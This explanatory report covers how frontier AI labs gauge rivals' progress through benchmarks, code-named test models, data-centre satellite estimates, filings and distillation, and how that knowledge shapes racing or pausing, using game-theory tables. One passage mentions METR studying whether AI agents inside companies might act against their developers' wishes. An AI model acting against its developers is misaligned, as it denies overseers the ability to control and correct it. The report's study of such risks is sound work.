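# How Frontier AI Labs Watch Their Rivals, and How That Knowledge Affects Racing and Restraint

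## Why a lab's pace depends on what it knows about its rivals

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with several Chinese developers some months behind. They watch each other closely by testing each other's released models, comparing scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), tracking who is building data centres and who is hiring whom, and listening to rumour. Competitive intelligence is what a lab learns or infers in these ways about a rival's capabilities and plans. It affects safety because labs set their pace partly in response to one another. Racing means developing or releasing faster, or with less safety work, because of what a rival is doing or seems to be doing. Restraint means slowing, pausing or holding back work that a lab could have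 done.

On 20 January 2026, the heads of two of these labs discussed their pace together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", so that society could get the transition right, and added that this would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to outdo people at everything in perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. "I prefer your timelines," Amodei replied, according to the transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

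The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, remarked that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an "enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down would be very hard to get. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the adversary he meant, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

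Later accounts simplify this exchange. *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model of such a race by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens by reporting that both men favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis did answer "I think so" to a question of that kind, but on a different panel, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In the joint session, Amodei talked about a slower pace but never mentioned a pause. Both accounts also attribute to Amodei the remark that slowing down would be "better for the world", which the two transcripts attribute to Hassabis. Both men did say they would like to go slower, and Amodei said the hard part of enforcement lay in Beijing rather than London.

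### How close the leaders are

Minton Beddoes's suggestion is harder to follow when the leading labs are close together, and in late 2026 they are very close. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 169 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI has found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google's three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. If a leader made no progress for one quarter while the others kept to the trend, Google would catch up with it.

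By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Hong (2026) in an Epoch AI article on how well they handle real work. Mantell and Stewart placed the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, about six or seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's error ranges for several leading models of 2024 and 2025 are roughly three to five points wide, as large as the whole October gap between Google and the leaders. The order also changes with the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked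 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. A lab could therefore look at the same month's results and honestly conclude either that it was ahead or that it was behind.

All of these scores describe released models. Rivals have to guess the internal gap, the difference between a lab's best unreleased model and its best released one.

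### What a lab can do, and what it has to know

A lab that worries about the general speed of development can still race, and racing requires little knowledge of rivals. A lab can race out of fear of falling behind even when it has no idea what its rival is doing. A lab with excellent information can also race because it has seen the rival gaining.

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop or slow down only if named rivals do the same, or if some stated condition holds. It requires much more information, because someone has to establish whether the condition holds. A lab that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped cannot keep such a promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.

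Labs can also coordinate, which means settling the terms together beforehand, perhaps with an outside body to check on everyone. Hassabis proposed something like this in July 2026. As Semafor reported, the plan was for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it uncovered major risks, the frontier labs could then coordinate a slowdown. Under that arrangement the body would know about each lab's coming release before the public did, and possibly before the other labs did. (A lab may of course also stop alone, whatever the rest do. That was the moderator's suggestion, and neither man took it up.)

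How well any of this works depends on the quality of what labs know about their rivals, starting with its accuracy. A false alarm is a belief that a rival is further ahead, or closer to release, than it is. Labs can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a rival has stalled or stopped when it is working at full speed in secret.

Accurate news of a rival's action can still reach a lab too late. The time between the action and the lab learning of it is called the detection lag. Suppose one lab stops and its rival finds out four months later. At the recent rate of progress, the rival would have gained almost five points on Epoch's index by then, more than the gap between Google and the leaders in October. The lab that stopped first would have lost that much ground, and a lab that expects this may decide not to stop.

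The remaining quality is whether both sides know that both have the information. Suppose lab A pauses, and lab B learns of it from a leak and quietly pauses too. If A doesn't know that B knows, A will assume B is still pushing ahead and may well start up again, ending the pause even though both labs had held back and B's information was good. Economists call a fact common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Koh's account of how a race can end under full visibility relies on something like this, since a firm thinking of stopping can count on its rival seeing it stop.

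### One table, worked twice

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such knowledge matters. Suppose two labs, A and B, share a market worth 120, and each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause or continue. If both pause or both continue, each gets 60. If only one continues, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If either continues, there is also a chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the danger depends only on the leading firm, so a second lab at the frontier adds none.

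If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, every outcome in which at least one lab continues loses a tenth of its value. Each cell shows A's result first and B's second.

| Disaster risk 10% | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A continues** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (90 against 60) or continues (54 against 18). The same holds for B, so both continue and get 54 each, although they would get 60 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even knowing for certain what B will do would not change A's choice, because continuing is better for A either way. A penalty of more than 30 for breaking a joint pause would change the payoffs enough to remove the temptation to cheat, which is why people who see the situation this way talk about enforcement.

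Now raise the chance of disaster to 50 per cent and leave everything else alone.

| Disaster risk 50% | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A continues** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B continues, A should still continue, since 30 beats 10. But if B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, since 60 beats 50. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Its two stable outcomes are that both labs pause or both continue, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these figures, the switch happens at a 40 per cent risk, where the lone leader's payoff falls from 100 to the 60 that a joint pause guarantees. Fudenberg and Koh make the same distinction in general terms. When the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops.

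Pausing is the better choice for A only if the probability *p* that B will pause is above two thirds. On average, pausing gives A 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), and continuing gives it 50*p* + 30(1 − *p*). If A thinks B is equally likely to pause or continue, A continues. Suppose A then receives a report that B will pause, from a source that is right 60 per cent of the time. A's estimate of *p* rises to 60 per cent, which is too low to change its decision. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise the estimate to 80 per cent, and A would pause. Mediocre intelligence can therefore be useless to a lab that would like to stop. With the payoffs in the first table, continuing is better at every value of *p*.

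The tables leave out repeated interaction. Labs that face each other repeatedly can punish a rival that cheats, so even in a prisoner's dilemma it becomes useful to know what the rival did last month. The tables also assume that both labs judge the danger alike. If A puts the risk at 50 per cent and B puts it at 10, B will continue whatever A does, and A's best reply is to continue too. A might have paused if it had wrongly believed that B was equally worried, so in this case accurate knowledge of the rival removes restraint.

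Public remarks by Hassabis and Amodei don't settle whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's "I think so" is some evidence for an assurance game, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on while everyone else paused. But such a player would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and so might campaign for one. The two games differ in what a lab would do if its rivals had really stopped and it could continue unnoticed, and nobody asked either man about that. Amodei's emphasis on an *enforceable* agreement seems to fit a prisoner's dilemma better, at least where China is concerned, while his confidence about working things out with Hassabis seems closer to an assurance game.

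### When an innocent act looks like a threat

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes to make itself safer leave the other side less safe, even though neither means to threaten the other. The other side responds in kind, and neither ends up more secure. For example, if a country strengthens its army because it fears invasion, its neighbour sees the stronger army but not the reason for it, and may strengthen its own army in response.

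Rivals can interpret much of what a frontier lab does in two ways. A company may rent a huge block of computing power to serve its existing customers, but it could use the same chips to train a larger model. If it postpones a release for another two months of safety tests, outsiders see only that it has gone quiet, as it might if it were hiding a breakthrough. It may hire a team of security specialists as a precaution, or because it has something new to guard. A rival can see all or part of an action but not its purpose. It has little reason to believe a reassuring statement about that purpose, because the lab could easily make a false one.

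Doubt of this kind pushes a lab toward speeding up, because wrongly trusting a rival hurts it more than wrongly suspecting one. In the second table, a lab that pauses while its rival continues gets 10 instead of 30, and a lab that continues while its rival pauses gets 50 instead of 60. The first loss is twice the second, which is where the two-thirds threshold comes from. The suspicious lab ignores the harm a false alarm does to the other lab, which drops from 60 to 10. So a lab that would much rather stop speeds up to be safe. Its rival can't know that its own rented chips prompted the speed-up, and takes it as proof of bad intentions.

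Learning more about a rival can make a lab more willing to hold back or more eager to race. If the two labs in the second table could each see that the other had paused, both would have good reason to stay paused. But a lab might instead learn that its rival really is months ahead, or that the rival thinks the danger is slight and won't stop for anyone. Even news that a rival has paused can have either effect, because the lab may pause too or may see a chance to take the lead. The question is which kinds of knowledge encourage restraint, which encourage racing, and under what conditions.

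## What released models, benchmarks and release dates reveal

A lab can learn about a rival most easily by using the rival's product. Anyone can pay for access to a released model, so the lab can start testing it within minutes of the launch. If the model solves a hard problem, the lab knows for certain that the rival can build a model that solves it. But the rival finished that model some time ago and may have a better one by now.

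### Testing the model directly

Engineers use a test program to send their own tasks to a rival model's public interface, then compare the results with those of their own models. Ideally, the tasks are private, so the rival can't have trained on them. Outside evaluators work in much the same way. Epoch AI keeps each interface's default settings, adds no background instructions and publishes the models' answers so that others can check them.

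Small choices in a benchmark's set-up can change a model's score. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI compared four popular software packages for running benchmarks and found that they differed in how they worded questions and how much randomness they allowed in the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the same model scored anywhere from 74 to 80 per cent. When a model works as an agent, its score also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that controls it and gives it tools. Changing the scaffold alone moved scores by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A lab knows which scaffold suits its own model but has to guess which suits a rival's, so it will probably underrate the rival.

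Safety filters can distort the results further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, questions that triggered the filters got no answer through the public interface unless the tester turned on a fallback that sent them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, and that outsiders could not test Mythos 5 at all. A rival that can test only Fable measures the filters along with the model, and learns least about cybersecurity and biology, the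 subjects it might most want to know about.

### Reading the scores

Labs usually publish a table of their own benchmark scores when they launch a model. When Epoch AI reran the GPQA Diamond benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8 per cent, compared with the 86.4 Google had reported, and an older model from the French company Mistral scored 51.3, compared with a reported 48.6. Both differences are small enough to be noise. But a lab can make its model look better by choosing which scores to publish, so it has little need to falsify them.

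Independent rankings also depend on which tests their compilers choose. The software vendor Improvado compared scoreboards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and found that one showed a tie, another put Fable ahead by less than the margin of error, and Epoch AI's ranked Astra higher. Rankings still differed in November, when Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second and Kan and colleagues placed it first.

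Public test questions also end up in training data. *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38 per cent of them reuse earlier benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that a model has memorised the answers. Labs also sometimes train for a particular benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

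*How far behind are open models* reports that, on private benchmarks, the best open models matched closed models from eight to ten months earlier, and that public benchmarks understated this gap by almost half. The understatement may be larger still, because several of the "private" tests were not fully private. A leading lab that trusted public scores would have believed open-model developers were months closer than they were.

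Even careful tests contain mistakes. Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. A lab could have relied on the faulty version to see who was ahead, but it would have underestimated how good its rival was at mathematics.

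A test also stops measuring the best models well once they can solve nearly everything in it. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems used by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on the model's ability. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. A rival could tell from the result that the new model was better than the last one, but not whether it was slightly better or far better.

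Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses for each answer. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on Artificial Analysis's index, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as much as the median model, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* attributes OpenAI's apparent dominance of METR's measurements in late 2025 largely to thinking time. OpenAI was willing to release models that thought for many minutes. Its rivals probably had such models too, but were rarely willing to release them.

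Epoch AI's index uses each model's best result across all settings, as Aigazine reported, so it doesn't show the resources that result required. Some launch announcements include the time taken. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes per task. A competitor looking only at the scores would have missed the gain in speed.

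Rivals can learn more from system cards, the long documents that labs publish about a new model's training, abilities and risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for Anthropic's November models covers biological and cyber risks and Anthropic's own capability index, and includes a METR report on Mythos 5.2. A rival can learn from it which dangers Anthropic is testing for and how fast Anthropic thinks it is improving. But Anthropic decides what the card includes. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, said that companies share such information "on the timeline and in the format that they find most convenient".

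### Models under code names

Sometimes a lab can try a rival's model before it launches. Labs enter unreleased models under code names on LMArena, a public comparison site, to find out how people like them. A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes.

In late April 2024, a strong model with no listed maker appeared on the site as "gpt2-chatbot". OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that a later entry with a similar name had been a version of that model. In early April 2025, "Quasar Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. It was an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched on 14 April.

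A rival can try to identify who made such a model by asking it about itself, looking for phrases it often uses and comparing its typical mistakes with those of known models. The guess may be wrong, and in these two cases even a correct guess gave only a couple of weeks' warning. The votes show which answer people prefer, which may be the longer or friendlier one. The entry may also differ from the eventual product. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena, but Meta released a different version. A lab may also choose not to enter a strong model.

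### A four-month lead that lasted eight days

People at the labs follow Epoch AI's index. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, built a talk around his "uncomfortable relationship" with its graph. Its scores are also the easiest to convert into time, but in November 2026 that conversion was badly wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174. The previous best was 169. Since the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, the lead came to

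(174 − 169) ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or a little over four months.

On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new model, so Anthropic's public lead had lasted eight days at most.

Measurement error explains some of this. Epoch AI gave the earlier Claude Fable 5 a 90 per cent range of about three points either side of its score. If both November scores had independent errors of that size, the true difference could have been anything from half a point to nine and a half points, which is a lead of two weeks to eight months.

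The rate of 14 points a year is also an average, while the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch AI fitted its trend to record-setting models up to June 2026. Extended to 12 November, the trend gave a score of 168, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was high but not beyond what the trend allowed. Progress had also been faster since June. From Fable 5's 162.5 on 9 June to 174 five months later is a rate of about 27 points a year, and at that rate five points are worth just over two months. (This calculation ends on a record score, which exaggerates the pace.)

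The main mistake was to compare Anthropic's newest model with GPT-6 Astra, which was two months old and which OpenAI had already improved on. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra running internally on 9 November, because training and testing such a model takes more than a week. The four-month figure would have been right only if OpenAI had just started to improve on its September release.

Anthropic launched its model at most eight days before OpenAI. Which lab reached that level first also depends on how long each held its model before release, and the labs don't publish those figures. If, hypothetically, Anthropic held its model for six weeks and OpenAI for eight, OpenAI's extra 14 days would more than offset Anthropic's earlier launch, and OpenAI would have had its model at least six days before Anthropic did.

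Each lab knows its own holding time. OpenAI could tell on 9 November that the four-month figure was wrong from what it had on its own servers. Anthropic couldn't, and might have thought it had time to spare. A lab with nothing comparable in reserve might have been alarmed. The same public score could therefore lead one lab to relax and another to speed up, depending on what each had not yet released.

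On launch day, Mollick (2026) mentioned in passing, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the "inevitable competing models" that OpenAI and Google would soon release. His prediction was correct, and he didn't need an index to make it.

### Estimating the internal gap

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that models spend months inside a lab before release. Its example is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released for months. This wait is the detection lag for a competitor that relies on launches to learn what its rivals have built.

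Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026 that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said his team had become so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux had a product to promote, and outsiders can't check that figure. Three days later, though, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used a next-generation model that OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so competitors who had just got access to Astra were already a model behind.

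Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes both statements and asks whether a lab builds such a private lead faster than it loses it. If each unreleased model helps to build the next, a launch doesn't fully close the gap.

In late November Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). By then one of Anthropic's mathematicians had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a Claude research model that the public could not use. In the past, labs' internal models were ahead of their released ones mostly because ordinary testing took time.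 If labs begin to withhold their best models because they are dangerous, the gap will grow, and released models will become a poorer guide to what a lab can do.

METR has probably come closest to replacing employees' impressions with measurements. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used AI and how quickly it was improving. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, not ranking the companies. In a later progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at intervals is much more promising for this purpose than testing one model at its public launch.

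Neither that exercise nor Epoch AI's index seems to have produced a published figure for the internal gap, in points or months, that labs could use to compare themselves with one another. A rival can treat the latest release as a minimum but has to guess the rest. This is a serious problem for any theory in which labs stop because they can see each other's progress.

### Whether launches cluster

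Labs that keep releasing models within days of each other may be responding to each other, as they seemed to be in autumn 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in early September, just as GPT-6 Astra was coming out, as Stratechery noted at the time. In November, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon all came out within about ten days. But people notice busy weeks more than quiet ones, so it helps to count how often releases cluster.

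Epoch AI's table of dated scores allows a rough test of whether rival labs launch models close together. Between the start of 2025 and 13 August 2026, Anthropic beat its own previous best score at nine launches, OpenAI at eight and Google at six. Five times among these 23 launches, two different labs launched within a week of each other.

| Earlier launch | Later launch | Days apart |
|---|---|---|
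| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version), 5 June 2025 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 7 |

The 23 launches form 174 pairs in which the two labs differ. If the dates had fallen at random over those 590 days, each pair would have had about a 2.5 per cent chance of landing within a week of each other. Chance alone would therefore produce 4.4 such pairs on average, close to the five observed. The test is weak because it would have taken about nine pairs to make chance an unlikely explanation, so it could miss a moderate tendency to respond to rivals' launches. The data also end before the busy autumn.

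Even strong clustering would not prove that labs were reacting to each other. They buy similar chips at similar times and announce products around the same conference seasons, so their schedules could line up anyway. Sottiaux's team brought its plans forward from mid-2027 to OpenAI's autumn developer conference because its own model had sped up its work. If a rival had launched something the same week, outsiders would easily have mistaken the early date for a response.

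A lab might also react by delaying a launch to avoid sharing the week's attention, which would spread the dates out. When Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 5 February 2026, neither could have built its model in response to the other's, but one could have moved its announcement by a few days after a tip. To find out whether one did, an outsider would need to know the date each lab had planned before it heard about its rival.

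### When testing becomes copying

A lab that sends a rival's model thousands of questions to test its abilities can also keep the answers and train on them. Using one model's outputs to improve another is called distillation. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Disputes arise when a lab distills a competitor's model and the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

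OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Toner considers the evidence strong and Anthropic's account the most detailed. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer might make. But the total is far more than an evaluation needs. The benchmark on which Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has 206 tasks.

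Distillation mainly supplies training data, which lets the follower shorten or skip some stages of development. It can't reproduce a whole model, because the numbers that make up the model never leave the owner's servers. Toner found it unclear from public evidence how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, because their own researchers are innovative and other routes matter at least as much.

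Distillation makes each release riskier for the leading lab, because competitors can use the model as a source of training data as well as measure its performance. The lab therefore has a reason to delay the release or keep its best model internal. Blocking suspicious accounts is a milder defence, but as Toner pointed out, it is likely to catch legitimate customers as well. Some of those customers will be evaluators, whose long runs of test questions can look much like distillation.

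## What computing power, hiring and leaks reveal

Rivals can see some of the preparations for a new model long before its launch, because a large data centre takes more than a year to build and is too big to hide. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, builders were clearing land for a site in Abilene, Texas, by the end of May 2024, and its first building was fully running about 16 months later. In the meantime, anyone who bought satellite pictures could tell that a lot of computing power was coming, but not what OpenAI, the customer, meant to do with it.

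### How outsiders measure a data centre

AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands beside the building or on its roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts count the cooling units in a satellite picture and the fans on each unit. They then estimate the site's total cooling capacity from the size of the units, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, the analysts divide this capacity by an allowance for them to get the IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves.

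Permits provide a check on estimates of a data centre's power. Data centres keep backup diesel generators, and because these pollute the air, American builders have to file documents that show how many they will install and how powerful each one is. Companies also disclose a lot in press releases, earnings calls and, in Elon Musk's case, posts on X. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of the total power each building needs, including cooling. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

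To estimate computing capacity from electrical power, the analysts need to know which chips the data center uses. If the owner hasn't said, they rely on estimates of which chips the company has been buying, and assume that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold.

A lab can buy this kind of analysis instead of doing it itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies as business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

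Epoch AI thinks about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The sites it hasn't covered are far more uncertain. Its database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Small sites are easy to miss, and a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

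### One data centre, from megawatts to a training run

The Abilene site has eight buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each, or 824 megawatts in total. Epoch AI thinks the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, so eight like it would hold 400,000. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that most large training runs use, so the site's peak would be about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. Epoch AI also expresses this as 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match it.

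The size of a possible training run also depends on how close the chips come to their peak performance and how long the run lasts. Chips never reach their peak for long because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the main phase of training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of peak performance. Labs seldom publish the length of a run, so the 60 to 120 days below are an assumption.

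| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings running | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| IT power | 618 MW | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Chips | 300,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Peak operations per second | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Share of peak achieved | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Operations in the whole run | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |

The high figure is about six times the low one, even though Abilene is unusually well documented. If the power estimate came from fans alone and could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the high figure for eight buildings would be about nine times the low one. Even in the low case, the training run would be very large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

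The low case counts six buildings because Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six. Epoch AI estimated that the last two were running by 1 November by comparing building 8 with building 3. In March, building 8 looked about as finished as building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI reasoned that building 3 had started up in April, seven months after September. But in its own timeline, building 3 started in late May. With that date, the same reasoning implies that building 8 would be ready in late November.

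Estimates of progress at Abilene had already been too optimistic once. Epoch AI had expected four buildings to be running by 1 April 2026, but three weeks later a post by Oracle implied that only two were, and Epoch AI recorded the correction in its *Changelog*. Building permits had given March as the finishing date for buildings 3 and 4. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that, according to the builder's own press release, they were still not online in June. A rival who relied on the permits would have believed for at least two months that OpenAI had twice the capacity it had there. This was a false alarm, though nobody had set out to mislead anyone.

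Epoch AI has described two other mistakes that also made its estimates too high. It cut its projection for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert pointed out that some of the buildings were not for AI. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another, and its first estimate of the site's power was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Plans can also shrink. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took up the neighbouring site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

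### Why capacity doesn't settle capability

All three columns of the table assume that OpenAI would use all of Abilene for a single training run, but labs divide their computing between many jobs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing to serve customers and half for research and development. Most of the research half goes to experiments, generating training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax.

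If OpenAI used Abilene in those proportions, about a twentieth of the site's work would go into final runs. Over a year, that would be roughly 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the middle figure above. This estimate is crude because it mixes figures from two years and treats a share of spending as a share of operations. The true figure could also be higher than any in the table if OpenAI can link Abilene to other sites for one run.

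A lab's computing capacity also reveals little about how well the lab uses it. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5 as an exception. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute, so a rival that ranked the two models by training compute would have ranked them in the wrong order.

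The ranking of data centres depends on whether they are compared by electrical power or computing power. By late November 2026, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, drew 1,037 megawatts, the most of any that Epoch AI knew of. Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX, drew 946 megawatts but had about a third more computing power because it used different chips.

Adding up the computing power at all of a lab's sites is harder still, since cloud companies often keep secret which customer uses which building. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's middle estimates were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Outsiders can't see how Google shares its chips between its lab, its cloud customers and its other products, so the range for Google DeepMind ran from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google DeepMind might therefore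 have had much more or much less computing power than OpenAI.

Nobody has a reliable way to convert such figures into a lead measured in months. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) compared the two countries on funding, talent, computing and several other measures, and judged that China did not clearly lead on any of them. But its estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind came mainly from model scores.

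### What a stock-market listing discloses

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, and can face legal action over false statements in it. Two owners of frontier labs each filed one in 2026, and both filings revealed information that competitors would otherwise have had to guess.

SpaceX had taken over xAI, Musk's AI company, and was renting out some of its data centres. *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, in The Deep Dive, reported that SpaceX's prospectus, filed in May, showed Anthropic had agreed to pay it that amount until May 2029. Anthropic's other rivals learned about its new capacity from the filing, but SpaceX already knew because it was the supplier. Google is also both a rival and a supplier, and a draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $111 billion of computing from Google's cloud business,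 according to Parekh.

Anthropic's IPO filing in October gave a partial breakdown of its spending on computing. The company spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of this went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For 2025, Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which puts the customer share at about 40 per cent. The two sets of figures may use different definitions. If they are comparable, Anthropic was shifting its computing towards research while its sales were growing very fast, and a rival could read that as a sign of acceleration.

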